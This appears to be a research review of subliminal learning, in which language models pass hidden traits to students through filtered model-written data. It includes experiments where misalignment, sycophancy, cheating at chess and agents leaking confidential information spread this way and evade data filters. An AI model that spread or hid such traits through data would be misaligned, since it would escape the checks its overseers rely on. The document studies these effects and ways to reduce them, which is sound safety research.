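| The teacher's weights have moved only slightly | Long fine-tuning can move them so far that Jδ no longer approximates the change in outputs |
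| The trait is in the teacher's weights | A teacher with a system prompt has unchanged weights, so δ = 0 |
| The student takes one small step | It takes hundreds or thousands, and J changes along the way |
| The student uses plain gradient descent on all its weights | Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, and LoRA limits which changes are possible |
| The student matches the teacher's full outputs | It usually trains on sampled text, which reflects the teacher's probabilities only on average, and a filter has removed some of it |

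The missing δ is a serious gap. Most of the animal experiments used a system prompt, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

Researchers have examined the many-step case in small networks, where they can measure everything. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used a network with ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

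At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were aligned at 78% of the steps, but only barely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed this small shared component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs just as well. A very weak alignment, sustained over many steps, had therefore produced nearly all of the hidden learning. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a compatible result mathematically in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The exact guarantee disappears over many steps, but part of the update keeps the form that pushes the student towards the teacher's skill.

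Zhang and Chen found two limits on this effect in similar networks. First, as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, students at first learned more from it and then less, because the approximation behind the theorem broke down. Second, the effect depended on which outputs the student was trained to match. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student matched only the teacher's ordinary answers about digits. A narrow fully connected network passed on about 41% of the confusion, but convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in images, passed on almost none. Even in a small network, a shared start is not sufficient if the outputs reflect the trait too weakly.

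### The steering-vector account

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that does cover teachers with a system prompt, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a language model reads text, its layers pass along a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to them. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues propose that a prompt about loving cats has much the same effect as a steering vector, and that the student's training builds a similar vector into its weights.

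On this account, a vector has some effects on the teacher's writing that make sense to a reader, such as mentions of cats, and others that are arbitrary consequences of how this particular model works, such as a slightly higher chance of writing 7 after 4. The filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the arbitrary effects. The student can imitate those effects by acquiring the vector, which also makes it like cats. A different model represents cats by a different vector with different side effects, so training on the same numbers would not make it like cats.

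To find the teacher's vector, Blank and colleagues averaged the difference in activations with and without the trait prompt. They then tested the idea in several ways, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- During training, the shift in the student's activations became closely aligned with the teacher's vector. For control students the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.
- When they cancelled the vector while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers, almost no transfer followed. When they used the vector in place of the prompt, the trait did transfer.
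- Adding the student's own learned vector to the starting model made it show the trait. Undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.
- Across 16 animals, those whose vectors worked well for steering also tended to transfer well. For the four that produced no steering at all, nothing transferred.

This is good evidence that one vector carries much of the effect, because the researchers intervened on the vector rather than only observing it. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the vector did not reproduce the student's whole preference and removing it did not eliminate that preference. Blank and colleagues also found that students in three open models acquired no trait when training updated all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, or used plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

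### The LoRA account

Nief and colleagues studied the role of the adapter in about 10,000 runs, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. The percentage of answers naming the teacher's animal rose and then fell as they increased the adapter's rank, the number *r* that sets its size:

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
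|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. They think a very small adapter can't learn the teacher's number patterns, while a very large one can learn them directly. They suggest that a student with an adapter of intermediate size fits the numbers indirectly, by acquiring the animal preference.

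The trait also depended heavily on the system prompt. A rank-8 student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the cat in 39.0% of answers when that prompt was present and in 2.6% when the researchers left it out. Applying the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. A trait in a model on the Hub might therefore appear for users who keep the default prompt but not for those who write their own.

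The two accounts are fairly consistent. Nief and colleagues found that in adapters below rank 64, a single direction was enough to produce most of the effect, which is close to what Blank and colleagues found in the activations. They disagree about the optimizer. Plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam for Nief and colleagues, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

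Calling the effect a LoRA artifact may be too strong. Full fine-tuning has since transmitted traits in Pythia, a family of small open research models, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Even an effect confined to adapters would matter on the Hub, where adapters make up about 70% of the Qwen derivatives in the earlier table.

### A replication in three open models

OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues used, so nobody outside the company can repeat their main experiments. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the animal experiment on open models with the original code. Each teacher generated 30,000 answers, and 10,000 of those that passed the filter became the training set. The team trained five students on each set with rank-8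 adapters, and also trained a matching set of controls.

The original finding held in Qwen2.5-7B, with somewhat larger effects for the eagle, panda and phoenix. But students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and in Ministral 8B it nearly vanished for every kind of trait and task tested.

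The team suggests that finding out what makes Ministral different could show how to avoid the problem. The difference might also come from the training settings, since all these students used rank-8 adapters, and Nief and colleagues had found that preferences for eagles and wolves pass on far better at higher ranks. Llama 3.1 is a firmer negative case, because they tested it with three animals at a range of ranks and saw almost no effect.

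Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen control student chose Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher did so in about 78%. The same students also became more willing to answer such questions. This suggests that socially sensitive traits can transfer at least as easily as trivial ones, though the team tested only six politicians.

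When the researchers asked their teachers for chess moves instead of numbers, the traits passed on more weakly. Shorter numbers made the effect stronger, although the researchers had expected them to weaken it because a teacher has fewer ways to vary a single digit. A simple classifier trying to distinguish the panda teacher's numbers from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so inspecting a dataset in this way would not have revealed the trait.

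### Letter counting and ordinary answers

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested a setup closer to what developers on the Hub do, since nobody uploads number lists from an owl-loving model there as useful training data. A fine-tuned teacher wrote ordinary answers to general instructions, and a student trained on that text in the usual way.

The trait was skill at counting how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gets this right 27.3% of the time. The team fine-tuned a copy on 39,600 counting examples, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%. This copy, the teacher, then answered instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of general requests. The team removed every request or answer containing words related to spelling or counting letters, and kept 11,000 examples. It then fine-tuned a fresh Qwen3.6 model on these examples using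 a rank-32 adapter.

| Model | Letter-counting accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 before training | 27.3% |
| Control student, trained on the original model's Alpaca answers | 26.6% |
| Student trained on the counting teacher's Alpaca answers | 44.1% |
| Same, with adapters on attention layers only | 59.8% |

The control student saw the same instructions and trained with the same settings, so the gain must come from how the counting teacher answered. Limiting both the teacher's and the student's adapters to the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, strengthened the transfer, but Dubiński and colleagues say this is not standard practice. The 44.1% figure is therefore the better guide to transfer between models on the Hub.

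They also trained a different model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, on the teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, no better than its control. This fits the need for a shared starting point, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Nemotron scored only 9.8% before training, and guessing among the test's eleven possible answers would score about 9%. The team suspects that subliminal learning works best when it strengthens an ability the student already has, and Nemotron had almost none.

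The results complicate the steering-vector account, because students can apparently learn more than a single fixed vector added at one layer can express. The best system prompt the team tried raised Qwen's accuracy to only 29.8%. A steering vector trained directly on the counting task reached 48.8%, which beats the ordinary student but not the one with attention-only adapters. On words with 11 to 15 occurrences of the letter, more than the teacher had seen in training, accuracy was still 11.1% for the attention-only student but zero with the vector.

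In several other experiments in the same paper, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words at each position, rather than on the teacher's text. This method needs more than a published dataset, and it gives the student far more information about the teacher. When the teacher had been steered towards cheating, a Qwen3.6-27B student trained this way on number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games, up from 10.9% before training. In another test, the student learned part of an arbitrary mathematical function from the teacher's probabilities, but only the format of the answers from sampled text.

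Sampled text did transmit a hidden rule, to answer in French after a female name, but only with 4.5 million examples instead of 90,000. Datasets on the Hub usually contain only the text, so complex traits are probably less likely to spread there than the most striking results suggest.

Even the counting experiment differs from normal practice, because the student trained only on this teacher's answers. The trait was also a useful skill, and the team doesn't claim to know whether an unwanted disposition would transfer as easily.

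### Liminal training and the problem of drift

If inspection can't find the signal, developers might still limit what the student learns from it. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from its starting model early in training. The student minimises

ordinary training loss + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

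where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the starting model and the student give to each possible next word. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The idea is to hold the student back while it would be picking up the trait, and then let it learn the task.

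They tested five Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with number sequences and with reasoning traces for GSM8K mathematics problems. The table gives average changes from the starting model, in percentage points:

| Measure | Trait-free teacher, ordinary training | Teacher with the trait, ordinary training | Teacher with the trait, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the animal, after number sequences | +0.03 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
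| Probability of naming the animal, after reasoning traces | −0.17 | +3.32 | +0.85 |
| GSM8K score, after reasoning traces | +25.2 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Liminal training removed most of the average effect with little loss in mathematics performance, but results varied by model. Gemma3-4B still gained 4.1 points of animal preference from reasoning traces, down from 13.3, and Llama-3-8B lost about 7 points of its mathematics gain. A penalty applied only in the last pass worked less well than one applied early.

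The penalty may only delay a trait in some settings. When Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training on their digit network, the student learned more slowly at first but mostly caught up as the penalty faded, reaching 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without the penalty. We also don't know whether the method would stop harmful traits in language models, because Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misalignment between their open models. That failure is some evidence that the GPT-4.1 misalignment result does not easily extend to small open models.

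The same team found that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no assigned favourite animal also shifted the students' preferences. The probability of naming a particular animal could rise, fall, or jump and then return. Averages hide these changes because they go in both directions. The probabilities varied most for animals that a model already named often. The correlation between an animal's initial probability and its later variation was 0.87 for number sequences and 0.83 for reasoning traces.

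This makes apparent cases of transfer on the Hub hard to judge. If a fine-tune names pandas more often than its parent does, the developer can't conclude that the training text came from a model that favors pandas, because ordinary drift could produce the same change. Only a control student would distinguish the two causes.

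## Pythia and OLMo pairs: how much a common base matters

The experiments with number sequences suggest that a hidden signal needs a shared base. But in most of them, the student was either an exact copy of the teacher's starting model or a different model altogether, so they could not show which shared property mattered. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the shared properties separately and found that a trait could pass, usually weakly, even between models with different architectures, sizes and pretraining text.

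### Base models that differ in one respect

Pretraining starts from random weights, called the initialization, and then trains the model on a large collection of text, the corpus, in some order. Two base models can share all, some or none of these. Sharing an initialization is a much weaker connection than sharing a base model, because two fine-tunes of one base start from the same pretrained weights.

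Tang and colleagues mainly used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights. Researchers had already published variants of it with a different initialization, a different data order, or both. They also used 1-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on three different corpora.

Even in Pythia, a collection made for studying such differences, three published variants were wrongly described as having their own initializations. Tang and colleagues compared the saved weights and found that all three started from the original Pythia-160M's initial weights, so the team had to pretrain new models to compare different initializations.

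The researchers adapted the usual number-list procedure to raw pretrained models, which complete text but do not answer questions. They fine-tuned each teacher on 50 unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with the same animal. They then trained students through a LoRA adapter on 10,000 of the teacher's number lists. Controls trained on lists from the teacher's base model instead. Finally, they gave each student 50 new unfinished sentences and measured the probability it assigned to the animal's name.

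### Students that beat every control

Each run's result depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Tang and colleagues therefore trained tens of thousands of students with different settings and counted what they call exceedances. An exceedance is a student that gives the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same animal and the same pair of base models, whatever settings the controls used.

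Suppose 30 controls for one pair give "dog" probabilities between 0.4% and 2.1%. A student at 2.5% counts as an exceedance, but one at 2.0% does not, even if the control with matching settings reached only 0.5%.

Some students will beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, the team randomly chose which run to call the control within each group of runs with the same settings, then recounted. They repeated this shuffle 20,000 times. When Pythia students shared the teacher's base model, 5,806 of 6,000 runs beat every control. In 95% of the shuffles, the count was 258 or lower.

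The gains below are in percentage points over the control with matching settings, and they cover only the runs that were exceedances:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
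| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same base model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Different initialization and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
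| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, far more runs beat the controls than expected by chance, so none of these shared properties is strictly necessary for transfer. But this shows only that transfer happens under some settings. In the fourth row, 81% of the runs failed to beat the controls, and the median of 0.8 points covers only the other 19%.

A common base model still made by far the largest difference. In another test, the team kept the teachers and their numbers fixed and changed only the student's base. The student that shared the teacher's base gained more at every measured stage of training in 70 of 72 comparisons with Pythia and all 15 with OLMo.

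The weaker ties are harder to rank. In Pythia, sharing an initialization clearly helped, while sharing only the data order was no better than sharing neither. In OLMo, the three conditions without a common base did not differ significantly. The Pythia figures also combine four animals whose results differed. When both initialization and data order were different, the median gain was 5.6 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs. For lions, models that shared only the data order produced no more exceedances than chance could explain.

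Repeating a base model's training recipe did not produce an equivalent base for passing on traits. The team pretrained Pythia-160M again with its original initialization, data order and nominal settings, but on eight GPUs instead of 32. Such hardware changes introduce small numerical differences that accumulate over training. A preference passed between this copy and the original only about as well as between models trained on their data in different orders. Developers who download the same file from the Hub start with identical weights, so these differences don't arise between their base models.

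### What could pass between unrelated models

The argument from shared weights doesn't explain why a trait would pass between models that started from different weights. A possible clue is that in these small models, much of the signal was in which numbers the teacher used most often. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers. They then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

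This differs from the results in larger chat models, where shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The difference may be partly because many of the Pythia teachers wrote only about one number per answer, which left little order for shuffling to change. That can't fully explain it, since the strongest OLMo teachers mostly did the same.

A preference for certain numbers is a simple signal, and two models that learned from similar text might connect those numbers with the same words even if their weights are unrelated. This is only a guess about the cross-model results, because the artificial lists were tested on students from the teacher's own pretraining run.

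A common base gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. The student wrote ordinary prose, and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B in both directions. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base.

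However, those probabilities include that of the word "bear", so they reveal the teacher's preference quite directly. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, the researchers left out 43 tokens that spell animal names. Transfer then fell sharply, and it almost disappeared with Pythia-160M as the teacher and Pythia-410M as the student. The number experiments are the better guide for the text-only datasets that are typical on the Hub.

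### Good teachers and good students

Swapping which model was the teacher and which the student often changed how much of the preference passed between them. To find out why, Tang and colleagues made teachers from 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, which are copies of its weights saved between pretraining steps 75,000 and 143,000. They then trained students from the same 13 checkpoints on each teacher's numbers.

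Two separate abilities explained most of the results. If M is the student's gain over its control, then

M ≈ *a* × *b*

where *a* measures how well the teacher's checkpoint transmits a preference and *b* how readily the student's checkpoint acquires one. This product accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation in 13 such sets of results, which covered ten Pythia models and four animals. Adding a term for how close together the two checkpoints were raised this to between 95% and 98%.

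Suppose that checkpoint X has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, while checkpoint Y has *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9. A teacher made from X raises the preference of a student made from X by only 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The same teacher raises the preference of a student made from Y by 72 points. A teacher made from Y raises the preference of a student made from X by 3 points.

The checkpoint at step 85,000 showed a milder form of this pattern: numbers from its teacher affected students made from later checkpoints more than the student made from the same checkpoint, which acquired little from any teacher. The strength of the teacher's preference did not explain the differences, since teachers made from early checkpoints already named the right animal almost every time.

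A developer might test whether a model's text is safe to publish by training a fresh copy of its base on that text. Even if the copy picks up no traits, the text may still affect another model that learns such signals more easily. The separation into two abilities held in three of four OLMo pretraining runs, so it is not unique to Pythia, but researchers have not measured it in the larger chat models that developers usually fine-tune.

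### Training all the weights

Nief and colleagues had transmitted traits with plain gradient descent, while Blank and colleagues had not. Neither team found transfer when training updated all the weights. Tang and colleagues tested each combination on Pythia-160M with one dog teacher and one lion teacher. They tried a range of learning rates and trained for 20 passes over the same 10,000 number lists.

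| What the student trained | AdamW | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| A LoRA adapter | Transfer | Transfer, at least as strong |
| All the weights | None at any of eight learning rates | Transfer, but weaker than with an adapter |

Plain gradient descent worked with an adapter only at learning rates several hundred times higher than AdamW's. This may partly explain why Blank and colleagues saw no effect when they used it.

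The result shows that subliminal learning in a language model does not require an adapter. It doesn't show that ordinary full fine-tuning is risky, because training with AdamW transferred no trait and the students that did acquire one were badly damaged. Their loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats. After a rise of 1 nat, the model typically gives the correct next token about 37% of the probability it gave before, and after a rise of 4 nats, about 2%. One of the five dog students trained with plain gradient descent ended up predicting text no better than a program that uses only the overall frequency of each token.

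The failure with AdamW may also depend on the amount of data. Tang and colleagues cite another experiment in which full fine-tuning had no effect with 10,000 examples but transmitted a preference with far more. The main Magpie selections contain 300,000 conversations each, so a negative result at 10,000 offers limited reassurance.

### Limits of the study and the failed transfers

Pythia-160M is more than 40 times smaller than the 7-billion-weight models that many developers fine-tune, and it has had no chat training. The researchers implanted the preferences deliberately, mostly for animals that the models already favoured. They also implanted preferences for a few trees and colours, but no harmful dispositions. They searched through many settings for both teachers and students. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's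 general ability, although the OLMo-1B students lost very little of theirs.

Results from larger chat models were mostly negative. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and the reverse. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's favourite animal:

| Animal | Qwen before training | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before training | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
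|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Dog | 10.1 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Tiger | 8.4 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 6.2 |

Students built on four other sizes of Qwen2.5 trained on numbers generated by the cat-preferring Qwen2.5-7B teacher. Their preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points, while a student with the teacher's own base gained 65.7 points. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the letter-counting skill also failed to pass from Qwen to Nemotron.

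These results are compatible with the Pythia and OLMo study if transfer between separate bases is possible but small. Blank and colleagues compared each student with its starting model, not with a control student, and training on number lists can itself lower an animal's probability. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, numbers from a teacher with no preference cut the median probability of "dog" from 0.82% to 0.43%. A fall of that kind could hide a real gain of a percentage point or two. Tang and colleagues also had thousands of runs to find the settings that worked.

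Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, may also contribute. Pythia and OLMo-1B have similar ones, so the student and teacher split a list of numbers in much the same way. But the Qwen2.5 models all use the same tokenizer and transmitted nothing across sizes, so a similar tokenizer can't be the only condition.

For number lists, then, a different base gives strong protection in practice but no guarantee.

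### Natural text across model families

A common base seems to matter less for richer text than for lists of numbers, which can carry very little meaning. Tang and colleagues cite two other groups that passed preferences from one model family to another through natural-language text, after filtering out explicit references to those preferences.

One likely explanation is that related ideas remain in the text. Suppose a teacher model that prefers cats answers general questions, and a filter deletes every mention of cats. The teacher may still be slightly more likely than other models to recommend quiet evenings at home, sunny windowsills and scratch-resistant furniture. No single answer reveals the preference, but models of every family have learned from human writing to associate these things with cats, so thousands of such answers could push any of them toward the same preference. A number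 that is linked to cats only through one model's weights has no such shared meaning.

Spreading a trait through hints in the text is closer to spreading it through visible content than through a hidden signal, although a reader might not notice the hints. A stronger model might find them more easily than it could find a pattern in numbers, because they don't depend on the teacher's particular weights.

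Text written by a model from another family has also increased harmful behaviour. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The records contained no free-text reasoning, only instructions, tool calls and results. Dixit then tested how often the student leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace:

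| Training data | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Gemini's records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini's records, written as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's records of the same harmless tasks | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

The harmless records come closest to the accidental case because their creator asked for nothing bad. They still more than tripled the leak rate, which also seems to have depended on which model wrote them.

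It is less clear that a trait passed from Gemini to Llama. Dixit did not measure whether Gemini itself leaks information, and fine-tuning on harmless data is known to weaken safety training. The gap between Gemini's and Claude's records was also barely distinguishable from noise, and the main tests used single prompts. The experiment does show that checking each action for harm is not enough, even when teacher and student come from different companies.

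### Sibling fine-tunes that have drifted apart

Two siblings on the Hub fall between these extremes. They started from the same finished weights, which is a much closer tie than a common initialization, but each has since been fine-tuned differently. The theorem for a shared starting point covers a student that is still an unmodified copy of the base. Sky-T1 met this condition because NovaSky started its training from the model that QwQ appears to descend from. A model that has already been fine-tuned on medical text no longer meets it when its developer adds a dataset generated by a sibling.

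The extension that follows is this reference's own reasoning and does not come from any of the papers. As before, θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, θ₀ + δ for the teacher's, and J for the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the outputs. The student now starts at θ₀ + *d*, where *d* is the change from its own earlier fine-tuning. If δ and *d* are both small, the student's first step is

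s ≈ ηJᵀJ(δ − *d*)

The gap between the two models is δ − *d*, and the inner product of this gap with the step is η‖J(δ − *d*)‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore still never moves away from the teacher as a whole. But the teacher's trait is part of δ, and

δ · s ≈ η(‖Jδ‖² − Jδ · J*d*)

This is negative if Jδ · J*d* is larger than ‖Jδ‖², which happens when the student's earlier fine-tuning moved its outputs in the same direction as the teacher's fine-tuning did, but further. Training the student to copy the teacher then moves its outputs back, which can weaken the trait.

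An example is a model with two weights and one output, where J = (1, 1). Suppose the teacher acquired its trait by raising the first weight by 2, so δ = (2, 0) and its output rose by 2. A fresh copy of the base would take the step η(2, 2), which raises its first weight and gives it some of the trait. A sibling with *d* = (1, 3) has an output that has already risen by 4, so it must lower its output by 2 to match the same teacher on the same data. Its step is η(−2, −2), which lowers its first weight and removes some of the trait.

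Suppose a control student, identical to the first sibling, trains on the outputs of the base model, which lacks the trait. It has to lower its output by 4, so its step is η(−4, −4), and its first weight falls twice as far as the first sibling's. The teacher's trait therefore made the first sibling's weight fall less. A developer who measured the trait in the first sibling only before and after training would see it decline and might wrongly conclude that the dataset was clean.

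In general, if J₀ is the matrix at the base model's weights and J_d the matrix at the student's, the difference between the two siblings' steps is

s − s_control ≈ ηJ_dᵀJ₀δ

and its inner product with δ is η(J_dδ) · (J₀δ). While *d* is small, the two matrices are nearly equal and the result is not negative, so the student moves towards the trait relative to its control. After enough separate fine-tuning, the same change δ may affect the student's outputs quite differently from the base's. The product can then be negative, and even the weaker guarantee fails.

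We can't work out from the algebra how far real siblings drift. Blank and colleagues came closest to measuring it with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two models with the same base. They found a steering vector for each of ten traits in each model, then checked whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict text that the other model had written while showing the trait. This helped in both directions, for ordinary text and, more weakly, for filtered numbers, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. A student could therefore fit a sibling's numbers better by acquiring the trait's vector, but Blank and colleagues did not train a student to test whether this happens.

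The transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may be a case of siblings affecting each other, if OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. The Pythia results offer some further support, since preferences passed between checkpoints of one model that were thousands of training steps apart. However, those checkpoints come from a single training run, whereas siblings diverge from their common base.

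None of these studies took two fine-tunes that different developers had published on the Hub, trained one on the other's text, and tested whether it picked up the other's trait. Such a test would need a control sibling trained on the base model's text, and ideally a student from an unrelated base, to separate a hidden signal from content that any model could learn.

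## Twenty rounds of retraining: whether a trait grows, holds or fades

The experiments described so far mostly stopped after one student. On the Hub, that student may write a dataset of its own, another developer may train on it, and so on. A trait that passed once could then grow from model to model, hold steady or fade. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed traits through as many as 20 such rounds and found that they mostly held or faded. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

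### Two kinds of chain

Suppose A, the Heron fine-tune that flatters users, generates a dataset. The next developer can train a fresh copy of Heron on that text, so only data passes from A to the new model. Or they can train A itself further, in which case the new model also inherits A's weights.

```
Data only:         Heron → A     Heron + text by A → B     Heron + text by B → C
Weights and data:  Heron → A     A + text by A → B         B + text by B → C
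```

In a data-only chain, every round starts from a model without the trait, so training on the data has to reintroduce it. A developer who trains the pretrained Llama-3-8B on Magpie-Air adds a link to this kind of chain. In a weight-and-data chain, the model already has the trait before training begins, as when a developer keeps improving a fine-tune with its own output.

### How the study measured growth

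Roe and colleagues worked with seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", and pessimism about Nvidia's stock. The basic loop was a data-only chain:

1. They fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples that showed the trait strongly. This produced the seed model.
2. The seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and other everyday matters.
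3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers.
4. The new model answered more questions, and the loop continued.

The questions didn't ask for the trait, but the answers could still show it openly, so the study is mainly about visible content rather than hidden signals.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for trait strength and, separately, for coherence. A run counted as amplification if any model from the fourth round onwards scored at least 15 points above the seed model. The team chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the scores. This rule includes runs with a single late spike but excludes those with a steady rise of 10 points.

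### Supervised fine-tuning and synthetic documents

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. Roe and colleagues tried this mainly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the Qwen model's bliss score stayed roughly level. In a longer experiment, the trait lasted all 20 rounds when the seed dataset was large enough.

Some runs with only a few dozen examples showed growth, but it was erratic. The lucky trait grew when the seed dataset had 24 examples and each later round had 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

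The team then repeated settings that had produced growth. When they kept the seed model and changed only the randomness in later rounds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, the trait grew in 1 of 170. The second figure probably understates how repeatable growth is. With so few examples, many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait, so later rounds could not amplify it.

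Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents from a neutral opening, to imitate how model-written web pages enter pretraining data. They used four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held or faded with 50.

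These were favourable conditions for growth. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that the researchers used extreme seed examples and purely synthetic data because more realistic setups had produced no amplification. Datasets that developers share on the Hub usually have thousands of examples, which is closer to the runs in which traits held.

### Preference training

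Traits grew far more reliably under direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer is marked as chosen, *y*⁺, and the other as rejected, *y*⁻. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(P(*y*⁺) / P₀(*y*⁺)) − log(P(*y*⁻) / P₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave that answer at the start of the round. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

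In Roe and colleagues' version, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. Each round continued from the previous round's weights. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, bliss and luck rose strongly over a wide range of settings, misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely rose. When the team restarted from the initial model each round, the growth mostly disappeared. One combination of settings still produced a small rise, which stopped after the second round.

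The difference comes from the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning trains a fresh copy to match its predecessor, and the copy usually ends up at or slightly below the predecessor's level. DPO trains on the difference between two models' answers. If the latest model is more superstitious than the initial one, that difference includes superstition, and each round pushes the model further in that direction. These pushes add up only if each round starts from the previous round's weights rather than the initial ones. In an invented example, a push of 8 points per round would then take a score from 50 to 58 and then to 66.

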